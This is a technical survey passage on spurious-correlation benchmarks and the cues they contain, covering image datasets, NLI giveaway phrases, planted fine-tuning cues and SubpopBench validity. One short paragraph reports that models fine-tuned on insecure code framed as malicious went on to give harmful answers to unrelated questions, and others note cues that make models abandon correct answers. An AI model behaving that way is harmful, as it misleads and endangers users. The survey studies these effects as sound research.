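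### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that nobody had added deliberately. Many training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often with the name of a carton factory, but none of the validation photographs of cartons do. To make ImageNet-W, they laid a similar transparent watermark over every validation image, which lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4%.

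The watermark raised accuracy on cartons from 48% to 88%. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so this is about 20 more correct answers. This is strong evidence that the network uses the watermark to recognise cartons.

The overall fall of 26.7 points is harder to interpret. The average probability that the network gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so most of the new errors were probably wrong answers other than "carton". Text across the middle of a picture also obscures the object. A control with an equally intrusive mark that has no link to cartons would separate the effect of obscuring the object from the effect of the link to cartons.

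Larger models and more training data reduced the problem but did not remove it. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across the models. CLIP, which classifies images without training on ImageNet, lost 3.6 to 4.9 points depending on the version, and its accuracy on cartons rose by 12 to 16 points. LAION, a web collection used to train some versions of CLIP, contains carton pictures with similar watermarks.

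"A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma" reports that methods that reduce reliance on one shortcut can also increase reliance on another on ImageNet, but this evidence is weaker than that from UrbanCars. For example, training on images with altered textures increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three photographs. Training on watermarked images increased the drop in accuracy on changed backgrounds from 5.19 to 5.34 points.

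### Datasets from text-to-image models

Pasting limits a benchmark to existing photographs and can leave visible edges. *Spawrious* (2023) instead used a text-to-image model to generate pictures of four dog breeds (bulldog, dachshund, labrador and corgi) in six settings (desert, jungle, dirt, snow, beach and mountain). An image-captioning model then filtered out unsuitable pictures. The 24 combinations of breed and setting are used in six benchmarks, which cover two kinds of correlation at three levels of difficulty.

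Each breed has its own background in the one-to-one versions, while a set of breeds shares a set of backgrounds in the many-to-many versions. Suppose bulldogs and dachshunds appear in the desert and jungle during training, labradors and corgis appear on snow and beaches, and the two pairs swap places at test. A model that uses only the background can narrow four breeds to two, so it gets 50% accuracy in training and 0% at test. A model that has learned to tell a bulldog from a dachshund perfectly could also score 0% if it used the background to choose between the pairs, so a low score does not show that the model learned nothing about dogs.

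In the original study, none of the robust training methods exceeded 70% accuracy on the hardest version when used with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers traced errors to the backgrounds by examining which breeds the models confused. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* reports that the official code for the many-to-many versions does not match the description in the original paper. Anyone reporting results on these versions should state whether they followed the code or the description.

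In Joshi and colleagues' SpuCoSun dataset, the label is the type of place in a real photograph (recreational, residential, cultural or infrastructure), and the cue is an object added with an image generator. For example, recreational scenes usually contain sports equipment, and residential scenes usually contain fruit or vegetables. The four types of place and four kinds of object give 16 groups. In each class, 98.5% of the training images have the usual object and 0.5% have each of the other three. The paper gives 28,092 as the total number of training images in one passage and as the number per class in another, so each rare group has either about 35 images or about 140.

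The dataset has two versions that differ only in how varied the cue is. In the fast version, the sports equipment is always a golf ball. In the slow version, it may be a golf ball, basketball or tennis ball, and a network takes longer to learn this more varied cue. The table shows worst-group accuracy. EIIL and SPARE, like Just Train Twice, infer the groups from an ordinary network.

| Method | Fast cue | Slow cue |
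|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.9 | 29.3 |
| Just Train Twice | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| SPARE | 66.3 | 62.2 |
| EIIL | 64.4 | 65.9 |
| Balancing known groups | 64.4 | 69.9 |

The slow cue harmed ERM less but made two of the three inference methods worse. These methods assume that a network relies almost entirely on the cue early in training. When the cue takes longer to learn, the early network also uses the scene, so its mistakes no longer identify the rare groups. EIIL, the third method, did not get worse, but it fell behind balancing with known groups.

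A second dataset, SpuCoAnimals, uses ImageNet photographs of landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs, each with a common and a rare type of background. ERM scored 39.0% in the worst of the eight groups, and the best method scored 70.1%. The researchers acknowledge that comparing datasets cannot isolate the effect of more groups or classes, since adding either also changes the images and cues. The experiments on their new datasets also used a network pretrained with CLIP, while those on Waterbirds and UrbanCars used one pretrained on ImageNet.

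### Generated images for training and validation

Other recent work leaves the test photographs alone and generates additional images for training or tuning. SAGE, which Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, designed for datasets without group labels, works in four steps:

1. Cluster the training images within each class, using features from CLIP.
2. Fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion with a new word for each cluster.
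3. Generate as many images as the training set contains, mostly from small clusters, and train an ordinary network on both.
4. Generate a smaller set that is balanced across the clusters, after merging near-duplicates, and refit the network's last layer on it.

They tested the last step separately by training networks on the original images and refitting the last layer on either a curated set of real images with balanced groups or a generated set. The table shows worst-group accuracy for generated sets of three sizes. MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs whose surroundings differ between training and test.

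| Dataset | Curated | Generated, small | Generated, medium | Generated, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 89.7 | 84.1 | 88.6 | 85.9 |
| CelebA | 62.8 | 80.2 | 82.6 | 79.5 |
| MetaShift | 69.5 | 62.6 | 68.5 | 73.4 |

On Waterbirds, the best of three sizes of generated set was 1.1 points behind the curated set in worst-group accuracy, a difference of seven birds. But picking the best size uses test accuracy, and the other two were 3.8 and 5.6 points behind.

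The apparent advantage on CelebA depends on a weak baseline. The same paper lists 88.3% for the standard version of last-layer refitting with curated images, which repeats the random subsampling and penalises large weights. Luo and colleagues did neither and got 62.8%. Their experiment shows that generated images can replace curated ones in this simplified procedure, but not that generated images are better.

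The clusters are also less informative on Waterbirds than they seem. On average, 93.7% of the images in a cluster share the same type of background, but a single cluster for each class would reach 86.0% on the images used for this check, because most birds have the matching background. On CelebA, the corresponding figures are 98.2% and 58.0%.

The content of generated images matters more than their number. Adding images from an unmodified generator, prompted only with the class name, lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 73.2% to 70.5%. The generator probably puts water behind waterbirds, which repeats the correlation. Adding the same number of images from SAGE raised accuracy to 77.5%. But each figure comes from one random seed, and ERM's scores varied by about four points between runs.

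Yadav and colleagues also found that generated images alone were not enough. Without GRSSL's feature-matching step, GroupDRO scored 89.6% on their repainted backgrounds, below the 91.6% they list for it on the original data.

Comparisons between these methods are still unreliable. DDB, which uses a generator to rebalance the training set, has a worst-group accuracy of 93.0% on Waterbirds in the SAGE paper and 88.4% in the paper by Yadav and colleagues. This difference determines whether DDB ranks above or below both new methods.

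### Artefacts and images that do not fit their labels

A generator can leave traces such as unusual textures or blurred edges. If these traces occur more often with one label, they become a new spurious cue. Suppose someone balances the backgrounds of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set by adding 1,001 generated images of waterbirds on land to the 56 original ones. Every generated image then shows a waterbird, so a network can learn to predict "waterbird" from these traces. This rule works on the generated training images but not on the test photographs, which have no such traces.

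One precaution is to generate images for every group at the same rate, or to pass all training images through the same generator. Another is to train on balanced generated images first and then on real ones, an approach that Luo and colleagues describe in earlier work. SAGE mixes real and generated images and draws more from small clusters, so the share of generated images can differ between groups. A direct check is to train a classifier to tell real from generated images and see whether its output predicts the label.

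In a fully generated dataset such as Spawrious, every image contains traces of the generator, so their presence alone cannot identify the breed. The generator may still draw one breed in a typical pose or style, which a network could use as a cue. Testing a network trained on balanced generated images with real photographs of the same breeds would show whether it learned something that applies beyond generated images.

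Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, tried to stop networks from using edited regions at all. They compare each edited image with its original to find the pixels that changed, and add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \alpha\,\bigl\| (1-M) \odot \nabla_{x} f_y(x) \bigr\|^2 .$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where the image is unchanged and 0 where the generator changed it, and $f_y$ is the network's output for the correct class. The penalty grows when changes to the edited pixels would alter that output. On Waterbirds, accuracy rose from 71.4% with edited images alone to an average of 80.7% with the penalty. The penalty discourages use of the background in general, so this gain cannot show how much harm the artefacts had done.

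The method also assumes that the generator changed only the background. If the generator altered the bird too, the penalty would teach the network to ignore part of the bird. Moderate errors in the mask had little effect, though. Enlarging or shrinking the region marked as bird by 30% lowered performance by less than one point.

Wrong labels are a separate risk, because a generated image takes its label from a prompt or from the image it replaces. Yadav and colleagues label each new image with the class of its source photograph and the background named in the prompt. If the prompt specifies a lake but the generator produces a forest, the bird's class label is still right but its group label is wrong, which directly affects GroupDRO.

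Automatic checks find some of these errors. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, a segmentation model detected a dog in more than 99.9% of the Spawrious images, and most of the failures were pictures with a tiny dog in the distance. This does not establish that the dogs are the right breed. To check the breed, people who cannot see the prompts could label a random sample from each of the 24 combinations.

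*Inference Dynamics* (2026) applies stricter checks when moving Spawrious dogs onto new backgrounds:

- Two models have to agree on the outline of the dog, which must fill between 5% and 90% of the image.
- The dog keeps its original pixels, position, size and pose.
- The new background comes from an image in the same data split, so training scenes cannot leak into the test set.
- The software removes the other dog from that background and produces three candidates, and a further check looks for leftover parts of an animal.
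- The researchers exclude an image if the edge of the frame cuts off much of the dog, if the outline is in several large pieces, or if all three candidates fail.

Such exclusions can themselves introduce bias. If pale dogs on snow fail the outline check more often than dark ones, the remaining images no longer have the intended balance and are easier on average than the full set. A paper that uses filtered images should report the number rejected in each group and the cue strength recalculated from the remaining images.

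## Text benchmarks for language models

In text, the spurious cue can be a word, a format or a topic. Adding a word is easier than changing an image's background, but it can change the sentence's meaning and therefore its correct label. Most language models are also pretrained on a large part of the internet, so a cue may affect their answers before a researcher adds it to a benchmark.

### Natural language inference and its giveaways

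In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). For example, the premise "A dog is running in a field" entails "An animal is outside", contradicts "The dog is asleep" and is neutral with respect to "The dog is chasing a ball".

SNLI, a standard dataset, has about 550,000 training pairs. The premises are captions of photographs, and crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Many workers negated the premise to write a contradiction, replaced specific words with general ones to write an entailment, or added a purpose or feeling to write a neutral hypothesis. The wording of the hypothesis therefore often reveals the label.

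Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, measured this by training a small language model, ELECTRA-Small, with and without the premises. It scored 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The hypothesis-only model corresponds to the colour-only rule in Colored MNIST, and Román Jaimes argues that NLI scores should be compared with its 61.6% instead of with chance. A score above 61.6% can still depend partly on cues that give away the label.

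To find the phrases responsible, Román Jaimes scores each two-word phrase $w$ and label $l$ by

$$\log \text{count}(w,l)\cdot\log\frac{P(l \mid w)}{P(l)} .$$

Here $\text{count}(w,l)$ is the number of training pairs that have both the phrase and the label. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in a contradiction. "In the" occurs 33,127 times, about 13,900 of them (42%) in contradictions. An older version of the score uses the count instead of its logarithm and ranks "in the" (3,269) above "nobody is" (1,962). With the logarithm, "nobody is" scores 8.3 and "in the" about 2.2.

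Colour is present in every coloured-digit image, but the phrase "nobody is" occurs in only about 0.3% of the training pairs. Researchers using a text benchmark therefore have to report how many examples contain the cue, as well as how well it predicts the label.

### Balancing the phrases with a language model

Román Jaimes kept each hypothesis and had GPT-5 mini rewrite the premise so that the label changed. In one pair, the hypothesis that some boys are outside became false when the model put their trampoline indoors. Two language models then checked each rewritten pair, and the dataset includes only pairs that both approved. The validation set has 468 original pairs containing the strongest giveaways and 468 rewritten versions.

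In this set, "nobody is" predicts contradiction with probability 0.50, down from 1.00 in the original training data. With three labels, 0.50 is still above chance, because the rewriting turned contradictions into entailments and the phrase still never occurs with the neutral label. Each hypothesis appears twice with different labels, so a model that reads only the hypothesis can score at most 50%. The hypothesis-only model scored 49.3%, close to that limit.

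Román Jaimes reports that the rewriting also changed the mix of classes. It swapped entailment and contradiction, and turned half of the neutral pairs into entailment and half into contradiction. Neutral pairs fell from a third of the data to a sixth, and the other two classes rose to 41.7% each. ELECTRA scored 81.6% on the balanced set, 7.8 points below its original score, and part of that fall may come from the new class mix. Averaging the accuracies of the three classes would remove this effect. Writing three premises for every hypothesis, one per label, would keep the classes equal and give each label a probability of one third for any phrase.

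None of the rewritten premises belongs to a neutral pair, so a model that detects machine writing in a premise can rule out the neutral label. Generated images can cause the same problem when they are more common in one class. Training a model on the premises alone would show whether traces of machine writing help it predict the label.

Román Jaimes also reports consistency, the share of hypotheses for which a model gets both the original and the rewritten pair right. ELECTRA's consistency was 63.5% and its accuracy was 81.6%, and Román Jaimes takes the gap as a sign that the model is often right for the wrong reasons. However, a model with the same accuracy and randomly scattered errors would have a consistency of about 67%, so most of the gap would be expected anyway. The pattern of errors is better evidence, because the two scores imply that ELECTRA got both versions wrong for only about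 one hypothesis, while random errors would produce about 16 such cases. A model that often gives the same answer to both versions would show this pattern, because that answer is usually right for one of them.

Fine-tuning on similar pairs raised consistency to 81.0% but lowered accuracy on the original validation set to 84.1%. Mixing in a fresh sample of the original training data at every pass kept that accuracy at 88.4% and gave the same consistency. Both the training and validation pairs target the strongest giveaways, so the improvement may not extend to giveaways that nobody listed.

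### Several test sets and partial correlation

Test sets that differ from the training data in different ways can reveal other weaknesses. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of open language models, OPT and OLMo2, on 128 examples from SNLI or MultiNLI, then tested each model on seven other NLI datasets. They removed the neutral pairs because datasets can differ in how they label them. This left two labels, so chance accuracy is 50%.

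The table shows accuracy for the largest model in each family after training on SNLI, averaged over three runs.

| Test set | Content | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | Image captions | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MultiNLI | Many genres of speech and writing | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | Science exam questions | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | General entailment | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | Cases where simple word-matching rules fail | 58.8 | 66.7 |
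| ANLI | Examples that people wrote to fool models | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | Sentences with scrambled word order | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT leads by 16 points on SciTail and trails by 20 on PAWS, so a study with a single OOD test set could have ranked either model first.

Boglioni and colleagues also asked whether a model that improves on one OOD test set improves on the others. Scores on all of them tend to rise during training as the model gets better at the task, which makes them correlate. Partial correlation removes this shared influence. For each test set $d$, the researchers fitted a curve $f^d$ that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. They then correlated what was left over at each checkpoint $t$:

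$$e^d_t = A^d_t - f^d(A^{\text{ID}}_t), \qquad \rho^{d_1,d_2} = \operatorname{corr}(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2}) .$$

The table shows an invented example with four checkpoints and two test sets, A and B. In this example, the same straight line gives the predicted accuracy for both test sets.

| ID accuracy | Predicted OOD | A | B | A minus predicted | B minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 55 | 57 | 53 | +2 | −2 |
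| 70 | 60 | 58 | 62 | −2 | +2 |
| 80 | 65 | 63 | 67 | −2 | +2 |
| 90 | 70 | 72 | 68 | +2 | −2 |

The ordinary correlation between A and B is 0.77, because both rise with ID accuracy. The partial correlation controlling for ID accuracy is −1, so whenever the model does better on A than its ID accuracy predicts, it does worse on B than predicted.

In the real data, the signs of the partial correlations followed no clear pattern. They could differ between models for the same pair of test sets, and between pairs for the same model. Larger models did not have consistently stronger correlations, and the choice of training dataset made little difference. An unexpectedly good score on HANS is therefore weak evidence that a model will also do well on PAWS.

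Some of the mixed signs may be noise. OPT stayed near 50% on PAWS and WNLI, where small differences between checkpoints mean little. Checkpoints from the same run are also not independent, and each model had only three runs. The accuracy table is stronger evidence for using several test sets than the sign of any one correlation is.

### Planting a cue in fine-tuning data

Planting a cue gives the builder more control than searching for existing ones. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used a topic as the planted cue in restaurant reviews scored from 0 to 4 for sentiment. In the training data, reviews that mention ambiance always score 3 or 4, and the rest score 0, 1 or 2. Each prompt also lists the topics in the review, which makes the cue easier to learn. The test data reverse this correlation. If the reversal is complete, a model that used the topic to choose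 between high and low scores would have 0% accuracy, as with the swapped backgrounds in Spawrious.

Their method adds a sentence to each training prompt describing the cue, for example that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment. It leaves the sentence out at test. The hope is that the model learns to use the cue only when the prompt mentions it. The experiment used Llama 3 8B Instruct, with at least ten training runs per condition, and had several controls:

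- **No planted cue in the data:** Compared with a model trained on such data, the best sentence recovered most of the accuracy that the cue had cost.
- **An unrelated sentence:** Sentences about food or shoe size worked much less well, so changing the prompt between training and test was not enough.
- **The usual sentence with clean data:** Adding it to training data without the planted cue did no significant harm.
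- **The model before fine-tuning:** The researchers measured how much each sentence made this model rely on the cue. This correlated at 0.90 with accuracy after training.

The method requires knowing the cue in advance, and it does not erase what the model learned about the cue. When instructed in a test prompt to use the ambiance cue, the model relied on it more than a model trained without the added sentence did.

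Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, used the same kind of cue with seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the models on the biased reviews, then trained them to agree with their own answers across samples or prompts. Errors due to the cue fell in half of 173 runs, as would be expected by chance. Africa and Mani excluded runs in which the first stage had not made the model rely on the cue. This check is useful because no method can remove a reliance that the model never had.

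Researchers can also plant patterns in the answers. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) put a pattern in 10% or 90% of the preferred answers in their training data. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains on the preferred answers alone, with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and a related method, both of which also use worse answers. The table shows accuracy averaged over three Llama models. The first three patterns are for questions about a document, and the last two are for maths problems.

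| Pattern in preferred answers | Supervised, 10% | Supervised, 90% | DPO, 10% | DPO, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contain a date | 39.9 | 42.3 | 31.1 | 30.2 |
| Come from the last 70% of the document | 43.9 | 32.0 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| Are all "no answer" | 46.5 | 10.8 | 30.9 | 28.4 |
| Contain certain common words | 55.1 | 56.7 | 77.5 | 78.1 |
| Are numbers from 1 to 5 | 53.8 | 64.3 | 78.7 | 77.9 |

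The rises in accuracy do not show that the models resisted the pattern. A needless date does not make an answer wrong, so a model can learn to add one without becoming less accurate. Counting the dates in the models' answers would test this more directly. Supervised fine-tuning also uses only the better answers, so with that method a date cannot separate good answers from bad ones.

DPO's scores barely change, but this may be because DPO altered the models less. It ran for one pass over the data at a learning rate of 0.000003, compared with three passes at 0.00002 for supervised fine-tuning. The study does not report scores for the untrained models, which would show how much each method changed them, and it has no condition without the planted pattern.

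In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included both of these controls. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems, rewarding it for correct final answers. The model could search the web or run Python code. In one experiment, every factual question began with a line naming a web index as its source. They then added this line to maths problems, where searching does not help, and measured how much more often the model searched.

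| Model | Extra searches, DeepMath | Extra searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Trained without the cue | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| Trained with the cue | +19.9 | +39.2 |

The figures are in percentage points. DeepMath and GSM8K are collections of maths problems. On DeepMath, the model trained with the cue scored 53.4% when the line was present and 54.0% when it was absent, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the change in behaviour.

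A second cue told the model to put its final answer inside tags. In the model trained with this cue, the instruction lowered accuracy on DeepMath by 8.6 points. But it also lowered accuracy by 3.6 points in the untrained model and by 5.2 points in the model trained without it. Without those controls, the whole 8.6-point drop would look like an effect of the planted correlation.

For the second cue, the researchers also varied the share of cued training examples that were factual questions. The instruction raised searching on DeepMath by 21.7 points when that share was 100%, 12.1 at 90%, 11.7 at 80% and 0.0 at 70%. Each figure comes from one training run, so the apparent threshold between 70% and 80% needs to be checked with more runs.

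The words in the cue also mattered. Adding lines associated with Python code to the factual questions raised searching on maths problems by at most 3.5 points. The planted correlation was equally strong, so the difference probably depends on what the model had learned about those words earlier.

### Which controls survive pretraining

When a pretrained language model is fine-tuned on a benchmark, cue strength describes only the fine-tuning data. A phrase that is uninformative in that data may still have predicted something in the pretraining data. The same is true of cues for the pretrained image networks used on Waterbirds, but a Colored MNIST network that starts from random weights learns about colour only from the benchmark.

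Researchers also cannot be sure that the test examples are new to the model. Boglioni and colleagues tried two methods to detect whether their models had seen the NLI test sets, but most results were inconclusive. OLMo2's training data are public, but the team found them harder to search than expected.

Comparing the same example with and without the cue still shows how much the cue affects the model, because everything else in the prompt stays fixed. Showing that fine-tuning caused the effect also requires comparing the model before and after fine-tuning, and even that comparison can mislead. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies cues that make a model abandon a correct answer. Most of the base models it tests already follow such cues in plain text, and fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations, none containing a cue, was enough to make it follow cues in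 chat format. A study therefore needs two controls: the model before fine-tuning, and a model fine-tuned in the same format without the planted correlation.

A control model can also train on data that contains the cue. In *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), models rate image quality, and the control models train with cues assigned independently of the human ratings. Both models therefore see the cue in training, but only one can use it to predict the ratings. The study tests four cues, including an arbitrary A/B identifier and an irrelevant repeated sentence, when each is aligned with the ratings, independent of them, reversed or removed. Training with a correlated cue raised the rank correlation with human ratings by 0.026 to 0.069 over the control when the cue was aligned, and lowered it below the control when the cue was reversed. The controls stayed between 0.814 and 0.825 in all conditions.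 The untrained model already responded to two of the cues, descriptions of the image's source and numerical hints, so an arbitrary identifier better isolates the effect of training.

Sometimes every training example shares the unwanted property, and the researcher cannot remove it without rewriting the data. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a dataset of insecure code whose examples all seem to come from someone hiding malicious intent. Models fine-tuned on it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. In an earlier experiment that kept the insecure code but presented it as educational, this broader misbehaviour did not appear. Changing the framing while keeping the task fixed separates the influence of the code from that of the apparent intent, without any knowledge of the pretraining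 data.

With an open model, researchers can control part of what it sees in training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) studies words such as "Alright" that often begin worked solutions in the training data and help a base model to reason. The researchers changed "Alright" to "Duck" throughout the training data for the model Olmo. After training on the edited data, "Duck" worked nearly as well as "Alright". When they also placed "Alright" before one-letter flashcard answers, using it as a cue gave lower accuracy than using no cue, while other opening words still helped. These results are direct evidence that the word's effect came from the training data, but such experiments require access to that data and the means to train on an edited copy.

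## Do the benchmarks agree on which method is best?

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published scores and found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, the dataset of objects in different surroundings. The scores came from SubpopBench, a collection of datasets and methods that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Change is Hard*.

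### What SubpopBench measured

Yang and colleagues tested 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training over 10,000 models. They describe each input $x$ by its core features and an attribute $a$, such as the background, and split the probability of a label into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

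The three factors are, in order, the evidence from the core features, the evidence from the attribute, and how common the label is. In the Waterbirds training set, 23% of the birds are waterbirds. If a bird's shape gives no evidence either way, a water background raises the probability of "waterbird" to 85%, and a land background lowers it to 1.6%.

The study distinguishes four types of shift, and a dataset can have several. Besides spurious correlation, they are attribute imbalance, where some attribute values are rare in training; class imbalance, where some labels are rare in training; and attribute generalisation, where some attribute values are missing from training, either altogether or for certain labels.

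Without group labels, existing methods consistently beat ERM under spurious correlation and class imbalance. They improved on it little under attribute imbalance and not at all under attribute generalisation. Balancing the data while training only the last layer produced most of the gains. This agrees with Izmailov and colleagues' finding that ERM's features are good enough on Waterbirds, but shows that the finding holds only for certain shifts.

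High worst-group accuracy also had a cost. On CelebA, reweighting the groups raised it from 62.6% to 89.7%, but the lower of the two classes' precision fell from 76.4% to 63.2%. (Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct.)

### Choosing a model by its worst class

SubpopBench also tested stopping training when accuracy on the worst *class* in the validation set peaks, a selection rule that needs no group labels. On average across six representative datasets, this rule gave a worst-group accuracy 1.8 points below the best possible stopping point, compared with 15.0 points below when training stopped at the highest overall accuracy. Over all 12 datasets, the gaps were 2.4 and 10.2 points.

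How well the rule works depends on what the validation set contains. The hypothetical Waterbirds model from earlier correctly classifies 60% of waterbirds on land and 96% of those on water. Its worst-class accuracy is 78% on a validation set with balanced backgrounds, but 94% on one with the training skew, where waterbirds on land are rare. The supplied Waterbirds validation set is balanced, and the rule lost only 0.8 points there, compared with 5.0 on CelebA. Delzer and Bender warn that validation sets with plenty of minority examples make correction methods look more robust than they are in practice.

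Worst-class accuracy would not help with data like the training environments of Colored MNIST, because it would favour a model that uses colour, just as average accuracy does.

### How firm is the conflict?

The table shows worst-group accuracy for six methods in two of SubpopBench's settings. SubpopBench chose models by their test accuracy in the setting with group labels, and by worst-class accuracy on validation data in the setting without them. LISA trains on blends of images from different groups. CRT refits the last layer on data balanced by resampling, while ReWeightCRT refits it using reweighting to balance the data.

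| Method | Waterbirds, group labels | NICO++, group labels | Waterbirds, no group labels | NICO++, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep feature reweighting | 91.0 | 23.7 | 89.0 | 38.0 |
| LISA | 88.7 | 42.7 | 77.5 | 30.0 |
| CRT | 79.7 | 43.3 | 76.3 | 33.3 |
| GroupDRO | 78.6 | 37.8 | 73.1 | 31.1 |
| ReWeightCRT | 78.4 | 23.3 | 76.3 | 33.3 |
| ERM | 69.1 | 37.6 | 69.1 | 35.0 |

Bell and colleagues used the scores with group labels. In those scores, deep feature reweighting ranks first on Waterbirds and second to last on NICO++. Without group labels, it ranks first on both.

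A shortage of data may explain the difference. NICO++ has 60 classes and six kinds of surroundings, which makes 360 groups. Deep feature reweighting refits the last layer on a balanced validation set, and balancing 360 groups probably discards far more images than balancing 60 classes. With group labels, its *average* accuracy on NICO++ was also low, at 75.6% against 84.5% for ERM. The method's worst-group accuracy on NICO++ also depended on how the ResNet had been pretrained, ranging from 4% to 40% in another experiment in *Change is Hard*.

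The negative correlation between worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and NICO++ depends heavily on one method, deep feature reweighting. Over the 19 methods in the published tables, the correlation is about −0.15. It rises to +0.18 without deep feature reweighting, and to +0.33 if ReWeightCRT is also excluded.

The NICO++ scores are also imprecise. The builders aimed for 50 test images per group, but two methods scored exactly 33.3% in every run. That score is impossible with 50 images, so the worst group must be smaller in those cases. If it had ten images, a score of 40% would have a standard error of about 15 points.

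Other disagreements are harder to dismiss. MMD, which matches feature distributions across groups, scored 14.8 points above ERM on Waterbirds and 38.2 points below it on CelebA. Rankings can change even between two versions of one dataset. On Joshi and colleagues' SpuCoSun photographs, balancing known groups scored 2.6 points above deep feature reweighting when the cue was slow to learn, and 3.8 points below it when the cue was fast to learn.

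*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* offers a theoretical reason for such differences. The cues in Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds are simple and their link to the label changes strongly, which suits methods that use group information. More complex and subtle shifts, as in much of DomainBed, may not meet the conditions those methods need.

### Three requirements for a valid benchmark

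Researchers usually deal with conflicting results by averaging over benchmarks. Bell and colleagues object that this mixes benchmarks that measure different things, and propose three requirements for a benchmark of spurious correlations:

- **ERM failure:** Ordinary training must do worse on some groups than on others. The test is the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups.
- **Discriminative power:** Different methods must get different scores. The test is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
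- **Convergent validity:** A benchmark must agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones.

Testing convergent validity requires a definition of "similar". Bell and colleagues argue that the relevant property is how much harder the spurious cue makes the task. This depends on how strongly the cue predicts the label and how easily a model can learn the cue and the core feature. Mutual information, a common measure of how closely cue and label are related, covers only the first of these factors. For a colour cue, it would be just as high if the network saw only grey images and could not use colour.

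### The difficulty statistic $K$

To measure this difficulty, they train the same network twice. One copy, $M_{\text{ERM}}$, uses ordinary training. The other, $M_{\text{RW}}$, uses a loss that gives each example a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, which penalises reliance on the cue. They then compare the probabilities that the two copies give to the correct labels in the worst test group (WG):

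$$K = \log \frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{\text{ERM}})} .$$

The published values of $K$ are small enough to be averages per example. In that case, the Waterbirds value of 1.32 would arise if ERM typically gave the correct label a probability of 0.20 and the reweighted copy gave it 0.75, because $\log(0.75/0.20) = 1.32$. A value near zero means reweighting makes little difference, and a negative value means it makes the predictions worse.

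Bell and colleagues checked $K$ on altered datasets, reporting the results as plots:

- Raising cue strength raised $K$ on both Waterbirds and CelebA.
- Adding noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds lowered $K$, because the cue became harder to use. A plain grey background had the same effect as complete noise. When background and label were uncorrelated to begin with, the noise did not lower $K$.
- Adding noise to the birds raised $K$, because the core feature became harder to use.
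- Randomly changing the background labels made $K$ less able to detect the cue.

Mutual information cannot measure either kind of image noise. It also ranks Waterbirds (0.37) above CelebA (0.06), although CelebA has the higher $K$.

They built two further datasets as controls. Citybirds follows the Waterbirds recipe with the same group sizes, but uses urban backgrounds (streets and downtown areas) and rural ones (farms and fields). It should behave like Waterbirds, and its $K$ is also 1.32. Animals vs. Plants, with a $K$ of 0.22, has the same group sizes too, but its cue is whether the photograph comes from Asia or Europe. A linear classifier on the features of a pretrained network could not identify the continent better than chance, so the label is strongly correlated with the continent but the dataset has no usable shortcut.

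### Which benchmarks pass

Bell and colleagues scored each benchmark's convergent validity by plotting its correlation with every other benchmark against the difference in $K$. The score is how steeply the correlation falls as that difference grows. A score of 0.41 means a drop of 0.41 for each unit of difference in $K$.

| Benchmark | $K$ | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
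|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
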